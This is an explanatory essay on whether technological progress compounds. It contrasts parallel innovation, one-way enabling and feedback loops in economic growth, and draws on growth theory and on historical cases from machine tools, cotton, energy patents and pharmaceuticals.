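# Whether technological progress compounds: parallel innovation and feedback loops in economic growth

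## Economic growth and three meanings of "compounding"

Economic growth is the increase over time in what an economy produces. Economists usually measure it by output per person, which is gross domestic product (the value of everything a country produces in a year) adjusted for inflation and divided by the population. In the United States, output per person rose nearly seventeenfold, from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, according to *The Facts of Economic Growth*. Growth was steady over that period, averaging about 2 per cent a year.

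Much of this growth comes from better technology, and writers on technology often add that its progress compounds. The word can mean that later technology builds on earlier technology, which is true of nearly everything people have made. It can mean that technology improves by a constant percentage each year. Or it can mean that the percentage itself keeps rising, which would make the future quite different from the past if it continued for long. People often mistake evidence that inventions build on one another for evidence that progress is speeding up. Understanding why this is a mistake requires some basic economics of growth.

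### Measuring technology by what is left over

An economy can raise output per person by giving workers more machines, or by finding better ways to use the workers and machines it already has. To isolate the second source of growth, economists use *total factor productivity*, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Statisticians can't observe it directly, so they work out how much of the growth in output comes from growth in the inputs and count the remainder, or residual, as growth in total factor productivity.

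The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) makes this calculation for American private business outside farming. In 2025 capital input, which includes equipment, buildings and software, grew 2.7 per cent. Labour input, meaning hours worked adjusted for the age, education and sex of the workforce, grew 1.1 per cent. The bureau weights the two by their shares of total costs, which gives growth of 1.7 per cent for the inputs combined. Output grew 2.6 per cent. The published residual is 0.8 per cent rather than 0.9 because of rounding.

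Over the longer period from 1987 to 2025, the residual averaged 0.9 per cent a year, while output per hour of work grew 2.0 per cent a year. Technology may explain more of that growth than the residual's share, which is just under half. Firms buy much of their new capital only because someone has invented a machine worth buying, and the accounts attribute the gains from that spending to capital.

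The residual also captures things other than technology. Alongside technological change, the bureau lists efficiency improvements, returns to scale, the movement of resources between uses "and other factors". If workers leave badly run firms for well-run ones, total factor productivity rises even though nobody has invented anything. Robert Solow, the economist whose 1957 paper gave the method its theoretical footing, also assumed competitive markets and constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input exactly doubles output. Under those conditions, a surge in demand should not change the residual. *Invariance Properties of Solow's Productivity Residual* reports that this test fails in many industries, mainly, it appears, because of increasing returns and market power. Rising productivity is therefore a usable but rather rough measure of technological progress, and it is more reliable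 over decades than over a year or two.

### Why one idea can serve everyone

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, treated technology as instructions for combining raw materials, and used iron oxide to show how those instructions improve. A century earlier, people could get visual stimulation from iron oxide only by using it as a pigment. By the time Romer wrote, manufacturers were putting it on plastic tape to record video.

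Instructions, unlike most economic goods, are *non-rival*, meaning that one person's use of them takes nothing away from anyone else's. A machine is rival, since two factories cannot run it at once. Human skill is also rival, though less obviously. In Romer's example, a person who can add can be in only one place at a time, and training a second person costs as much as training the first. A design, once it exists, costs next to nothing to copy. Its owner may be able to keep others from using it, through a patent or encryption, but it is still non-rival.

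Romer worked through the consequence with a maker of computer disk drives. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive, then builds a factory, hires 100 workers and turns out 100,000 drives a year. To double its output it needs a second factory and another 100 workers. It does not need to design the drive again. Now suppose the firm had also doubled the design effort, to 20,000 hours, and got a 30-megabyte drive that the same factories could make. With twice as much of everything, it produces three times as much storage. In symbols, let *A* stand for the stock of ideas, *X* for all the rival inputs and *F* for the output they yield. Then

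*F*(*A*, 2*X*) = 2*F*(*A*, *X*), but *F*(2*A*, 2*X*) > 2*F*(*A*, *X*).

Doubling the rival inputs doubles output, and doubling the ideas as well more than doubles it.

Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, a review of this work, notes that adding one computer to an economy makes one worker more productive, while adding the code for the first spreadsheet makes any number of workers more productive. Because workers have to share capital but can all use the same ideas, output per person depends on capital per worker and on the total stock of ideas.

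Non-rivalry explains why a growing stock of ideas can make everyone richer, but not how fast that stock will grow. An idea that a billion people can use at once may or may not help anyone find the next one. Arguments about how fast ideas accumulate sometimes rely too heavily on non-rivalry.

### Three claims and three paths

An *elasticity* measures how strongly one quantity responds to another. It is the percentage change in the first caused by a one per cent change in the second, with the other inputs fixed. If 10 per cent more researchers produce roughly 5 per cent more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries to researchers is about 0.5. Because an elasticity compares percentages, it does not depend on the units, which is useful for quantities such as "ideas" that are hard to put units on. In a simple power relationship, such as *Y* = *X*², the elasticity is the exponent, here 2.

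Later technology depends on earlier technology, because people make better tools with the tools they have. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI systems that speed up AI research, remarks that "a technology contributing to its own improvement" could describe almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. But this dependence implies nothing about how fast technology improves. Each course of bricks in a wall rests on the one below, for example, yet a bricklayer can keep adding the same few courses a day.

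The other two claims do concern speed, and an index of technology that starts at 100 is enough to tell them apart.

Suppose first that the index gains 2 points every year. This is additive growth, and after 25 years the index stands at 150. The annual growth rate falls from 2 per cent at the start to about 1.3 per cent by year 25, because the same 2 points are a smaller share of a larger index.

If the index instead gains 2 per cent a year, each gain is a little larger than the one before, because the same percentage applies to a larger base. This is *exponential growth*, as in a savings account, and it brings the index to about 164 after 25 years. Romer's *The Deep Structure of Economic Growth* gives a rule of thumb that the doubling time in years is 70 divided by the percentage growth rate. At 2 per cent, each doubling takes 35 years. American output per person has doubled about four times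 since 1870 on roughly this schedule.

If the growth rate instead starts at 2 per cent and rises in proportion to the level, reaching 3 per cent when the index is 150 and 4 per cent when it is 200, growth is *hyperbolic*. The index after *t* years is 100 / (1 − *t*/50), which gives 200 at year 25. The next doubling takes 12.5 years, and the one after that takes 6.25. Infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years, so the formula reaches infinity at year 50. No real quantity can become infinite, so the formula must stop holding before then.

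| Year | Adds 2 points a year | Grows 2 per cent a year | Growth rate rises with the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 110 | 110.4 | 111.1 |
| 10 | 120 | 121.9 | 125 |
| 25 | 150 | 164.1 | 200 |
| 40 | 180 | 220.8 | 500 |
| 45 | 190 | 243.8 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 200 | 269.2 | no finite value |

In all three columns, the yearly gain is a constant multiplied by the level of the index raised to some power. A power of 0 gives additive growth, 1 gives exponential growth, and 2 gives the hyperbolic path in the table. *The Origins of Endogenous Growth* (Romer 1994) points out that with any power above 1, the index reaches infinity at a finite date. That date may be remote. With a power of 1.1 and the same initial growth rate of 2 per cent, it is 500 years away, compared with 50 years for a power of 2.

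The top of the table should worry forecasters, because after ten years the slowest path is at 120 and the fastest only at 125. Real series are far too noisy to show such a gap. In FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a data series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, American total factor productivity grew 3.9 per cent in 2021 and fell 1.1 per cent in 2022, so one unusual year could hide the whole difference. Productivity has also lately grown at closer to 1 per cent a year than 2. For an index that starts out growing at 1 per cent, the additive and hyperbolic paths are only about one point apart after a decade.

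### What a long record can and cannot settle

A longer period makes exponential and hyperbolic growth easier to tell apart. If American output per person had followed the table's hyperbolic path since 1870, it would have reached infinity around 1920. It has instead grown at about 2 per cent a year throughout, which fits the exponential description.

Growth has not held at a constant percentage over longer periods either. In *Speeding-up and Missed Opportunities*, Romer started from an income of $40,000 per person in the year 2000 and projected 2 per cent annual growth backwards for a thousand years. This gave an income of a hundredth of a cent in the year 1000, too little for anyone to live on. Romer's data for the area of the present United States and twelve countries of western Europe put modern output per person at about 64 times its level in the year 1000, whereas steady 2 per cent growth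 would have multiplied it several hundred million times. The growth rate must therefore have risen at some point. These figures don't establish whether it rose gradually over centuries or jumped once and then stayed constant, and the two possibilities suggest very different futures. Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, thinks it distinctly possible that growth will accelerate again if machines automate intelligence, despite the 150 years of steady growth.

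Even a long and close fit can mislead. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to 24 estimates of world population covering some two thousand years, and the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports that the equation did better than many demographers' projections through the 1970s and 1980s, and that the actual population fell behind it only from about 1993. Yet the growth rate had peaked in the early 1960s, according to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, whom UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) cites. The acceleration had therefore ended some thirty years before the total clearly left the curve. Von Foerster's equation described the path of population well, but it left out the reasons people have the number of children they do, and those reasons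 changed.

The steady percentage growth of the United States over 150 years likewise doesn't prove that each idea makes the next one proportionally easier to find, because the number of people looking for ideas has grown enormously over the same period. Jones reports a typical estimate that research productivity, the growth rate that a given amount of research effort yields, falls by half every 12 years. At that pace, a country has to double its research effort every 12 years just to keep its growth rate constant. In this account, later ideas still build on earlier ones, but growth has stayed steady because research effort has expanded, and it would fade if the number of researchers stayed constant.

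Suppose a country's technology index has risen by exactly 2 per cent a year for a century. Several different processes could explain this. Each discovery might have made the next one easier, enough for a fixed number of researchers to keep up the pace. Discoveries might have become harder while a growing population supplied more researchers. Better technology might have raised output, and the extra output might have paid for more researchers, so that technology contributed to further technology through research funding. Or a dozen separate industries might all have responded to the same rise in wages without helping one another.

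All of these histories produce the same line on a chart, but they would diverge if, say, the population stopped growing or wages levelled off, and a forecast depends on what would happen then. An analyst who fits a power to this country's curve will get 1. That number describes how the index moved while everything else was moving too. It does not measure the elasticity of new technology to existing technology with researchers and capital fixed, which might be 1, 0.3, or below zero. Knowing whether the next century will look like the last requires knowing what caused what, which the chart cannot show.

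## Shared causes, one-way enabling and closed loops

Two technologies that improve over the same years can be connected in several ways, which can be drawn with arrows. "X → Y" means that if X had progressed less, with everything outside the two technologies unchanged, Y would also have progressed less.

- Shared cause: D → X and D → Y
- One-way enabling: X → Y
- Closed loop: X → Y → X

Two technologies have a shared cause when something outside both of them drives their development. If wages rise, a weaving firm may look for a loom that needs fewer workers while a farmer looks for a better reaper, and neither machine helps anyone build the other. Innovations that arrive together in this way are *parallel innovation*.

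In *one-way enabling*, one technology makes another possible or cheaper to develop, but the second has no effect on the first. Satellite positioning made ride-hailing apps possible, but the apps have not improved the satellites. An enabling technology can still leave its users with a lot of work to do. The economist Timothy Bresnahan describes information technology as an enabling technology because the firms that buy it have to invent their own uses for it, and often reorganise their business to do so.

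A *feedback loop* is a closed chain of causes in which progress in a technology leads to further progress in that same technology. For example, faster chips run better chip-design software, which engineers use to design faster chips. The loop runs through successive versions of the chip and the software, since a chip can't help design itself. Real cases also mix the patterns, since a war or a boom can spur two technologies that are already contributing to each other's progress.

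### Knowledge loops and income loops

The chip loop works through knowledge, with progress in one field making inventors in another more productive. In an *economic feedback loop*, progress raises output, and some of the gain pays for more research. A country with better ploughs can feed itself with fewer farmers and pay some of the people this frees to do research, including research on ploughs. The researchers don't need to use ploughs in their work, but somebody has to decide to spend the gains on research rather than on, say, larger houses.

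One way to tell these loops apart is to imagine that spending on research and equipment stays fixed. Chip designers would still benefit from better software, so their loop would continue. The plough loop would stop, because a better plough led to the next one only through extra spending. A recession can therefore break an income loop even if no knowledge is lost.

### Two counterfactual tests

Suppose X had come twenty years later, while any outside driver stayed on schedule. If Y would still have arrived on time, the two may simply share a cause. If Y would have been late, X helped to bring it about, and the next test is whether a delay in Y would have slowed X's *later* progress. It would in a loop, but not under one-way enabling.

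The first test can give a misleading "no". Inventors may have used X to develop Y, but would have found another route without it. Y would then have arrived on time anyway, so the test would show that X was dispensable even though it played a part. Historians also can't rerun history, so they have to rely on evidence such as who brought the problem to the inventor, what equipment the inventor used, and who bought the result.

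A simple example shows what the tests can detect that a chart misses. Suppose that in each of three economies, X and Y both start at 100 and grow 3 per cent a year for thirty years.

In the shared-driver economy, a government programme pays for improvements to both technologies. In the enabling economy, the programme pays only for X, and each improvement in X makes an equal percentage improvement in Y possible ten years later. (X was already growing before year 0, so Y has something to follow from the start.) In the loop economy there is no programme. Instead

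X′ = 0.03Y and Y′ = 0.03X,

where X′ and Y′ are the points that each index gains in a year. With both at 100, each gains 3 points. With both at 103, each gains 3.09, and so on, which makes 3 per cent a year.

At year 30 every index stands at 243. The government then ends its programme.

| Year | Shared driver: X and Y | Enabling: X | Enabling: Y | Loop: X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
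| 30 | 243 | 243 | 243 | 243 |
| 40 | 243 | 243 | 326 | 326 |
| 50 | 243 | 243 | 326 | 438 |
| 60 | 243 | 243 | 326 | 589 |

Both technologies stop growing at once in the shared-driver economy. In the enabling economy, X stops, but Y keeps growing for ten more years by drawing on X's earlier improvements. Anyone watching Y alone during that decade might think its growth was self-sustaining. The loop economy has no programme, so it continues as before.

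During the first thirty years, even the ten-year lag can't be detected, because growth is perfectly steady. Statistical tests can detect a lag only when growth is irregular, such as when a bad year for X shows up in Y a decade later.

If the programme keeps running but Y is held at 243 from year 30 to year 50, X still reaches 438 in the shared-driver and enabling economies. In the loop economy, X gains a flat 7.3 points a year and reaches only 388, with its growth rate down to 1.9 per cent by year 50. The twenty-year halt in Y leaves X about 11 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, a gap that would be easy to overlook in real data. Holding X constant instead distinguishes the other two economies, because Y still reaches 438 with a shared driver but stops at 326 if it depends on X.

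The loop sustains 3 per cent growth only because its equations make each technology's gain proportional to the other's level. If the gains rose less than proportionally, the growth rate would fall toward zero even though the loop was closed.

### American machine tools, 1840 to 1910

A machine tool is a power-driven machine for shaping metal. A lathe spins the metal against a cutter, a milling machine feeds it past a rotating toothed cutter, and a grinding machine wears it down with an abrasive wheel. American firms used almost no machine tools in 1820, but by 1930 American metalworking firms had about 1,050,000 (Thomson 2010, *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States*).

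*Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (Rosenberg, 1963) is the classic account of how this happened. Buyers use rifles, sewing machines, bicycles and cars for different purposes, but all four are made of precise metal parts that someone has to turn, drill, mill and grind. Their makers ran into similar problems and took them to the same toolmakers, who built up a common pool of knowledge. Rosenberg called this *technological convergence*, and *Technological change in ICT in light of ideas first learned* (Bresnahan, 2019) applies the idea to computing.

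Some of the shared progress had a shared cause. Before about 1840, Rosenberg notes, machinery cost so much to transport that each maker served a small area and built a wide range of machines. When railways cut freight costs, makers of many different machines could specialise, whether or not they helped one another. But machine makers had also contributed to the railways that later widened their market. Textile-machinery makers at Lowell, Massachusetts, were building locomotives from 1835.

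The links from one consumer product to the next look more like one-way enabling. Arms makers developed the milling machine and the turret lathe, whose revolving head lets a worker use several cutters in turn. Sewing-machine makers then adopted the armouries' methods. In 1878 Albert Pope made his first Columbia bicycles in a corner of a sewing-machine factory in Hartford, Connecticut. A sewing-machine company in Coventry had played the same role in England about a decade earlier, which suggests that the connection was not just a coincidence. By 1905, many factories that had made only bicycles in 1900 were mainly making cars. The bicycle might well have come later without sewing-machine factories, but there is little sign that the sewing machine's progress depended on the bicycle.

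The loop closes among the toolmakers, and the best-documented case is Brown and Sharpe of Providence, Rhode Island. The firm was making sewing machines by the late 1850s. Thomson traces the four major inventions of its founder, Joseph Brown, to problems in production. During the Civil War Frederick Howe, who ran a rifle armoury, asked Brown for turret lathes, and Brown designed one whose head revolved by itself. Howe also noticed that workers were making twist drills by hand and asked Brown to mechanise the job, so Brown invented the universal milling machine. In the 1870s Henry Leland, the head of Brown and Sharpe's sewing-machine department, persuaded Brown to build a universal grinding machine.

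In these stories, users' problems led to better tools. To form a loop, the better tools must also help people make later tools. Sales records show that other toolmakers bought them. William Sellers and William Bement, who ran leading tool firms in Philadelphia, had each bought Brown and Sharpe's universal milling machines by the mid-1860s. In 1902 Brown and Sharpe sold 118 machines to 41 other American toolmakers, about 8 per cent of its domestic sales.

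Workers also carried knowledge between firms. Thomson identifies 106 prominent Brown and Sharpe employees, almost 70 per cent of whom left for other firms. One who left, Charles Norton, had developed the company's grinding machines and went on to build much heavier ones. By one account, his machine for grinding car crankshafts did in 15 minutes what had taken skilled hand workers five hours.

Another loop linked machine tools and steel. Sellers, who also controlled Midvale Steel, authorised the engineer Frederick Taylor to run a long series of experiments there on how best to use machine tools. Taylor later developed alloys at Bethlehem Steel that let a cutting tool make heavier cuts at double the speed. Toolmakers then had to redesign their machines to take advantage of the alloys.

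If the sewing machine had come twenty years later, Brown's grinding machine might have been delayed too, but probably by less than twenty years. Bicycle makers would soon have brought toolmakers much the same problem, because they needed ball bearings, and only grinding could make hardened balls that were perfectly spherical and identical in size. This convergence of different industries on the same machining problems made toolmakers less dependent on any one customer, and probably made the loop as a whole harder to break.

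It is harder to say how much the loop contributed. American inventors took out fewer than one metalworking-lathe patent a year in the decade from 1836 and about 90 a year in 1920 and 1921, while employment in the machinery industry rose from 13,000 to 773,000. A shared cause, one-way enabling or a closed loop could each produce both increases. The location of the patents is better evidence. Between 1900 and 1921, Ohio, Massachusetts, Rhode Island and Connecticut had 29 per cent of the country's machinery workers but 59 per cent of its machine-tool workers, and their inventors received 44 per cent of the lathe patents. If toolmakers sold to a national market, an inventor in any state could expect a similar reward, so demand alone would not explain the concentration. Thomson thinks the most likely explanation is that people learned by making and using tools. But inventive machinists may have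 moved to the states where the tool firms already were, and the patent counts can't show whether they did.

 

Trebat argues in *Technological Advance and the “Military-Industrial Complex” in Early America* that the original impetus came from outside the industry. In this account, the US War Department sponsored decades of work on firearms production, and makers of consumer goods adopted the methods once their markets had grown large enough, so an outside driver was followed by one-way enabling. Trebat rejects two popular candidates for a shared cause, mass demand and scarce labour. Inventors had developed most of the basic machines by 1850, before the United States had a mass market. The economic historian Alexander Field found that British manufacturers in 1860 used more machinery per worker than American ones, which counts against the theory that expensive labour pushed Americans to mechanise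 first.

Trebat's account fits the early decades well. But the Civil War's rifle orders ended in 1865, and lathe patents rose from about 9 a year in the decade before 1865 to 54 a year in 1890 and 1891. By then, something other than arms orders was keeping invention going. The loop may not have been the only cause, because new customers kept arriving. After 1900, for example, the car industry took 25 to 30 per cent of all machine-tool output.

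### Crawford's flywheels

Jason Crawford, a writer on the history of technology, has made a much broader claim about loops. Crawford's Roots of Progress essay *Flywheels of progress* names seven self-reinforcing cycles: technology, wealth, science, markets, government, population and philosophy. Crawford compares them to a flywheel, a heavy wheel that is hard to start and hard to stop. *The Flywheel*, an April 2025 book chapter also from The Roots of Progress, develops the argument further. Some of the cycles close much better than others.

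Crawford's technology cycle combines several patterns. Precision machining enables many other machines, and using machine tools to make better machine tools closes a loop. Another of its examples, burning oil to drill for oil, is less convincing. The industry consumes its own product, but more oil doesn't by itself make anyone better at drilling.

The wealth cycle is a closed economic feedback loop because surplus pays for research that creates more surplus. Crawford argues that there was too little surplus to start the loop when half the workforce had to farm to feed the other half. The loop still depends on how people spend the surplus, and it would break if a society spent it all on palaces.

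Science and technology also form a loop overall. The study of electromagnetism led to electric power, and technology gave scientists the microscope and the thermometer. Individual branches may not form one, though. Engineers built LIGO, an observatory that detects gravitational waves, and astronomers have used it to learn a lot about colliding black holes, but that knowledge has not obviously improved any technology.

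In the original essay, the markets cycle runs only one way. Better transport and communications create larger markets, which make it worth building factories for specialised goods. The later chapter closes the loop by adding that larger markets also support more investment in transport and communications. American railways and machine shops fit this version fairly well.

Government is harder to fit into a closed loop. Good laws make a country richer and stronger, and other countries copy them, as Crawford says India and China did in recent decades. Copying spreads good laws but doesn't necessarily improve them in the country that had them first, and it slows down as fewer countries are left to reform. Research universities and venture capital, which the 2025 chapter discusses, are better candidates for a return link because people created them to meet needs that earlier progress had generated.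 If that progress had been slower, these institutions might well have come later, though Crawford gives little evidence on how much later.

For a long time, population and technology formed a closed loop. More people produced more ideas, and better farming and sanitation kept more people alive. Crawford thinks the effect on population may since have reversed, because wealth, education and technology have also lowered birth rates. If so, the loop still exists, but progress now reduces population growth and thereby slows later progress.

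Crawford uses "philosophy" to mean belief in progress. In the early seventeenth century Francis Bacon pointed to the compass, gunpowder and the printing press as reasons to put more effort into science, and his writings inspired later scientists. The links are plausible, but we can't tell from the reasons people gave how much less they would have done without them. Crawford suspects that this cycle has reversed too, as people became more distrustful of progress in the late twentieth century.

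Crawford concludes from these cycles that progress is exponential, and over very long periods faster than exponential. Closed loops alone don't make growth faster than exponential because, as Crawford points out, an economy that invests a constant share of its resources at a constant return grows at a constant rate. For growth to accelerate, the loops must also raise the return or the share, and Crawford argues that better science, infrastructure and institutions have done so over the long run.

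The chapter's main case study, the threshing machine, is mostly evidence of one-way enabling. A threshing machine breaks grain out of its husk, and English royal documents mention the idea as early as 1636. Early machines bruised the grain or fell apart. Around 1800, one source credited a single workman named Stevenson with almost all the threshing machines in England. Farmers adopted them widely only after machine shops set up to build steam engines could make them reliably and railways could deliver them. Earlier machine shops might have brought earlier threshing machines. The case would show a loop only if the threshing machine also sped up later progress in machine-making, perhaps by releasing farm workers for industry. Crawford's account doesn't cover whether that happened.

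## Independent innovations that respond to the same conditions

Parallel innovation also occurred in farm machinery. Inventors in England and Scotland tried more than 30 times to build a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831, according to Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), and Obed Hussey and Cyrus McCormick each built one in the United States. Many of these inventors probably didn't need one another's machines to get started, because they faced the same short harvest and could buy much the same gears and blades.

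Economists attribute clusters like this to prices, market size, or knowledge that reaches many people at once. Innovation that responds to prices, scarcity or market size is called *induced innovation*. John Hicks argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when one input becomes relatively expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Robert Allen's theory that high wages and cheap coal led to the British Industrial Revolution belongs to this tradition. Jacob Schmookler put more weight on sales, and titled one chapter of *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966) "The amount of invention is governed by the extent of the market". Designing a machine costs the same whether its maker sells ten or ten thousand, so a larger market makes more designs worth paying for.

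New knowledge can lead several people to similar inventions independently, even if prices and markets stay the same. Alessandro Volta's battery gave experimenters a steady electric current, and in 1804 the Catalan physician Francisco Salvá proposed a telegraph that would use it. Samuel Thomas von Sömmerring developed another in Germany five years later. Samuel Morse began work on his telegraph in 1832, apparently without knowing about either.

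### Why scarcity doesn't always attract invention

Prices and market size can give inventors opposing incentives. Daron Acemoglu's theory of *directed technical change* explains which incentive is stronger, and *Necessity is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon, 2014) applies the theory to the British cotton industry.

Suppose mills can make cloth from American or Indian cotton, and each kind of cotton needs its own machines. A machine maker pays a fixed cost to design a new machine, patents it and sells it to the mills. The value of the design is

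*V* = *k* × *p*^(1/*α*) × *Z* / *r*

where *Z* is the amount of that cotton the mills use, *p* is the price of the cloth they make from it, *r* is the interest rate, *α* is the elasticity of cloth output to raw cotton, and *k* is a constant.

If a good harvest doubles the supply of Indian cotton, *Z* doubles, and a machine for processing it has more customers (the *market-size effect*). But the mills also produce more cloth from Indian cotton, which lowers *p* and makes the machine less valuable (the *price effect*).

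Which effect is stronger depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), the percentage by which buyers change the relative amounts they use when the relative price changes by one per cent. If buyers switch easily, the price of the more plentiful cotton falls only slightly and the market-size effect is stronger. If they find it hard to switch, its price falls sharply and the price effect is stronger.

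Machine makers keep designing until a new design is worth the same for either cotton. At that point, the ratio of Indian to American designs is proportional to the ratio of spending on the two cottons. If *S* is the supply of Indian cotton relative to American, the ratio of designs varies as *S*^(σ − 1) and the relative price of Indian cotton as *S*^(σ − 2). Before any new machines arrive, the price varies as *S*^(−1/σ). When *S* doubles, the model gives these multiples of the starting values:

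| σ | Relative price before new machines | Ratio of Indian to American designs | Relative price after new machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 1.5 | 0.63 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 4 | 2 |

Hicks's prediction holds in the top row, where inventors favour the cotton that has become scarce. When σ is above 1, they favour the plentiful cotton instead. When σ is above 2, they favour it so strongly that its relative price ends up higher than before the good harvest. Acemoglu calls this *strong induced bias*, and some economists have used it to explain why the pay advantage of skilled American workers grew after the 1970s even as their numbers rose.

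In this version of the model, inventors do not learn from each other. A design costs the same however many others exist, so a burst of invention in both kinds of machine would be purely parallel.

### Salter's objection

In 1960 the economist W. E. G. Salter objected to the idea that high wages lead firms to look specifically for labour-saving inventions. A firm wants to reduce its total costs, and a dollar saved on fuel is worth as much as a dollar saved on wages, so when wages rise the firm should welcome any saving.

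A firm with a limited research budget has to choose between projects. Suppose it spends $60 million a year on wages and $40 million on fuel, and its engineers can either cut labour use by 10 per cent or cut fuel use by 15 per cent. Either project would save $6 million a year. If the price of fuel doubles, the fuel project would save $12 million and the labour project still $6 million, so the firm has a good reason to choose the fuel project.

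Salter's objection still matters for the *amount* of innovation. The firm might hire more engineers because its best project is now worth more, or it might move the ones it has. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1999) studied air conditioners and water heaters in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*. They found evidence that energy prices steered innovation, but not that they increased it. Technological change halved the total capital and operating cost of air conditioning, and its overall rate appeared to be independent of energy prices. Between 1960 and 1980 the typical air conditioner sold at Sears became much cheaper but not much more efficient, and in the following decade this pattern reversed. The study associated between a quarter and a half of the efficiency gains in new models over two decades with higher energy prices.

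### Cotton in the American Civil War

In 1860 Britain got 77 per cent of its raw cotton from the American South and 17 per cent from India. After the Civil War began in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded Southern ports, and British mills turned to Indian cotton, which was hard to use. The seeds were small and clung to the fibre, and middlemen often added dirt or salt water to make the cotton heavier.

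Hanlon collected British patents from 1855 to 1876 in 22 categories of machinery for preparing and spinning fibre. Three of them dealt with the main problems of Indian cotton: gins, which remove seeds; openers and scutchers, which loosen and clean compressed fibre; and the parts of carding machines that remove dirt. The other 19 served as a comparison.

Before the war, the three Indian-cotton categories received about 4 to 6 per cent of the patents. Their share rose above 15 per cent during the war and fell back to 6 per cent by 1867. Relative to the other categories, their patents roughly tripled. To check whether this was chance, Hanlon repeated the calculation for all 1,540 possible sets of three categories, and almost none showed as large a rise.

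Many patents are worthless, so Hanlon also looked at those whose owners paid to renew them after three years, fewer than one in five of the total. The number of renewed patents rose by at least as much, although the estimate is less certain. The new machines also seem to have worked. By Hanlon's rough calculation, mills wasted about 22 per cent of their Indian cotton in 1862 but only 16 to 18 per cent by 1866–68, while waste from other cotton hardly changed.

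Indian cotton at first became cheaper relative to American cotton, as expected when it suddenly became the more plentiful of the two. From late 1862 its relative price recovered, and it stayed at or above its pre-war level through 1874. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton had also become more plentiful relative to American, but contemporaries thought these supplies too small to justify much new machinery, and their relative prices stayed low. This comparison supports Acemoglu's theory, but it doesn't establish whether the elasticity was above 2, or by how much. One earlier estimate was 1.96, which would return the relative price almost exactly to its starting level. Hanlon's own estimates were above 5.5 but imprecise.

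Two technologies can respond to the same shock at the same time and still arrive years apart because one is harder to develop. Carding patents rose first, opener and scutcher patents peaked in 1862–63, and gin patents peaked in 1863–64. Hanlon explains this order by noting that many of the carding inventions were new parts for existing machines, whereas gins often needed new designs from firms with little experience of making them. Dobson & Barlow, a large machine maker in Bolton, sold no gins before the war and then went through four designs in four years. The order of the patents is therefore not enough to show that better carding machines led to better gins.

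### Oil shocks and energy patents

The energy crises of the 1970s provide a test across many more technologies. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, used American patents from 1970 to 1994 to measure how inventors responded to energy prices. Solar energy had one of the sharpest increases, from 10 patent applications in 1972 to 218 in 1975. Popp's *Lessons From Patents* (2003) summarises the results for 11 technologies. The long-run elasticity of patenting to energy prices was 0.354, so a 10 per cent price rise eventually led to about 3.5 per cent more energy patenting. More than half of this response came within five years.

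"More" here means a larger share of all patents. Popp used shares because the total can change for reasons unrelated to energy, such as new patent rules. Total successful applications by Americans fell from about 55,000 in 1971 to about 32,000 in 1985, according to the 1999 draft of Popp's study. A larger share is evidence that invention moved towards energy, but not that there was more invention overall.

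Ley, Stucki and Woerter studied 18 OECD countries over 30 years and found that a 10 per cent rise in energy prices led to 3.4 per cent more green innovations and a 4.8 per cent rise in the ratio of green to other innovations. Together, these figures imply that other innovation fell by about 1.3 per cent, so total innovation would have fallen if green innovations were less than roughly a quarter of the total. This is only weak evidence for Salter's view, because the two figures come from separate estimates and the gap between them is small, but it gives no support to the idea that expensive energy raises innovation in general.

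When innovation shifts from one field to another, much of the shift probably comes from different people doing the inventing rather than from inventors switching fields. *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition* (Dugoua and Gerarden, 2023) found that very few inventors patent both clean and dirty energy technologies, but estimated that clean patenting would still rise by about a third if the price of natural gas rose by the estimated damage from its carbon emissions (the social cost of carbon).

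Prices don't fully explain energy patenting, most kinds of which peaked in the late 1970s, while energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp argues that inventors had used up some of the better opportunities. Later inventors were less likely to cite each new energy patent, which suggests that the new patents gave them less to build on. Energy prices were a shared cause of invention across these technologies, but inventors in each field also drew on earlier inventions. Ignoring those earlier inventions distorts the estimated effect of prices. When Popp replaced his measure of useful existing knowledge with a simple time trend, higher prices appeared to *reduce* patenting.

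### Ageing customers and new drugs

The effect of market size on innovation is hard to measure because good new products also increase the size of their markets. An effective new heart drug increases sales of heart drugs, so sales and innovation would rise together even if companies paid no attention to sales.

Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by using changes in the age and income of the American population. They divided drugs into 33 categories and used surveys from the late 1990s to measure how much people of each age spent on each category. Holding these spending patterns fixed, they calculated how demographic change alone would have altered each category's market between 1970 and 2000. For example, the potential market for drugs that middle-aged people use grew as the baby boomers reached middle age.

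A 1 per cent increase in the size of the potential market led to 4 per cent more new non-generic drugs. Actual sales also rose by about 4 per cent, so innovation was roughly proportional to actual sales. Companies also seem to have planned ahead. Approval typically comes 10 to 15 years after the research, yet new drugs arrived when their markets grew, and drugs with new active ingredients arrived even earlier.

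*Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2015) later used newer data and methods and estimated a much lower elasticity of innovation to expected market size, 0.23. At that rate, doubling a market would bring only about 17 per cent more new drugs, and each additional drug would require about $2.5 billion of extra revenue. The two studies make it likely that larger markets attract drug research, but not that innovation grows as fast as sales.

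Acemoglu and Linn compared drug categories and controlled for changes that affected all of them. Like Popp's patent shares, this method can detect research moving to growing markets, but it can't show whether that research displaced work on other drugs.

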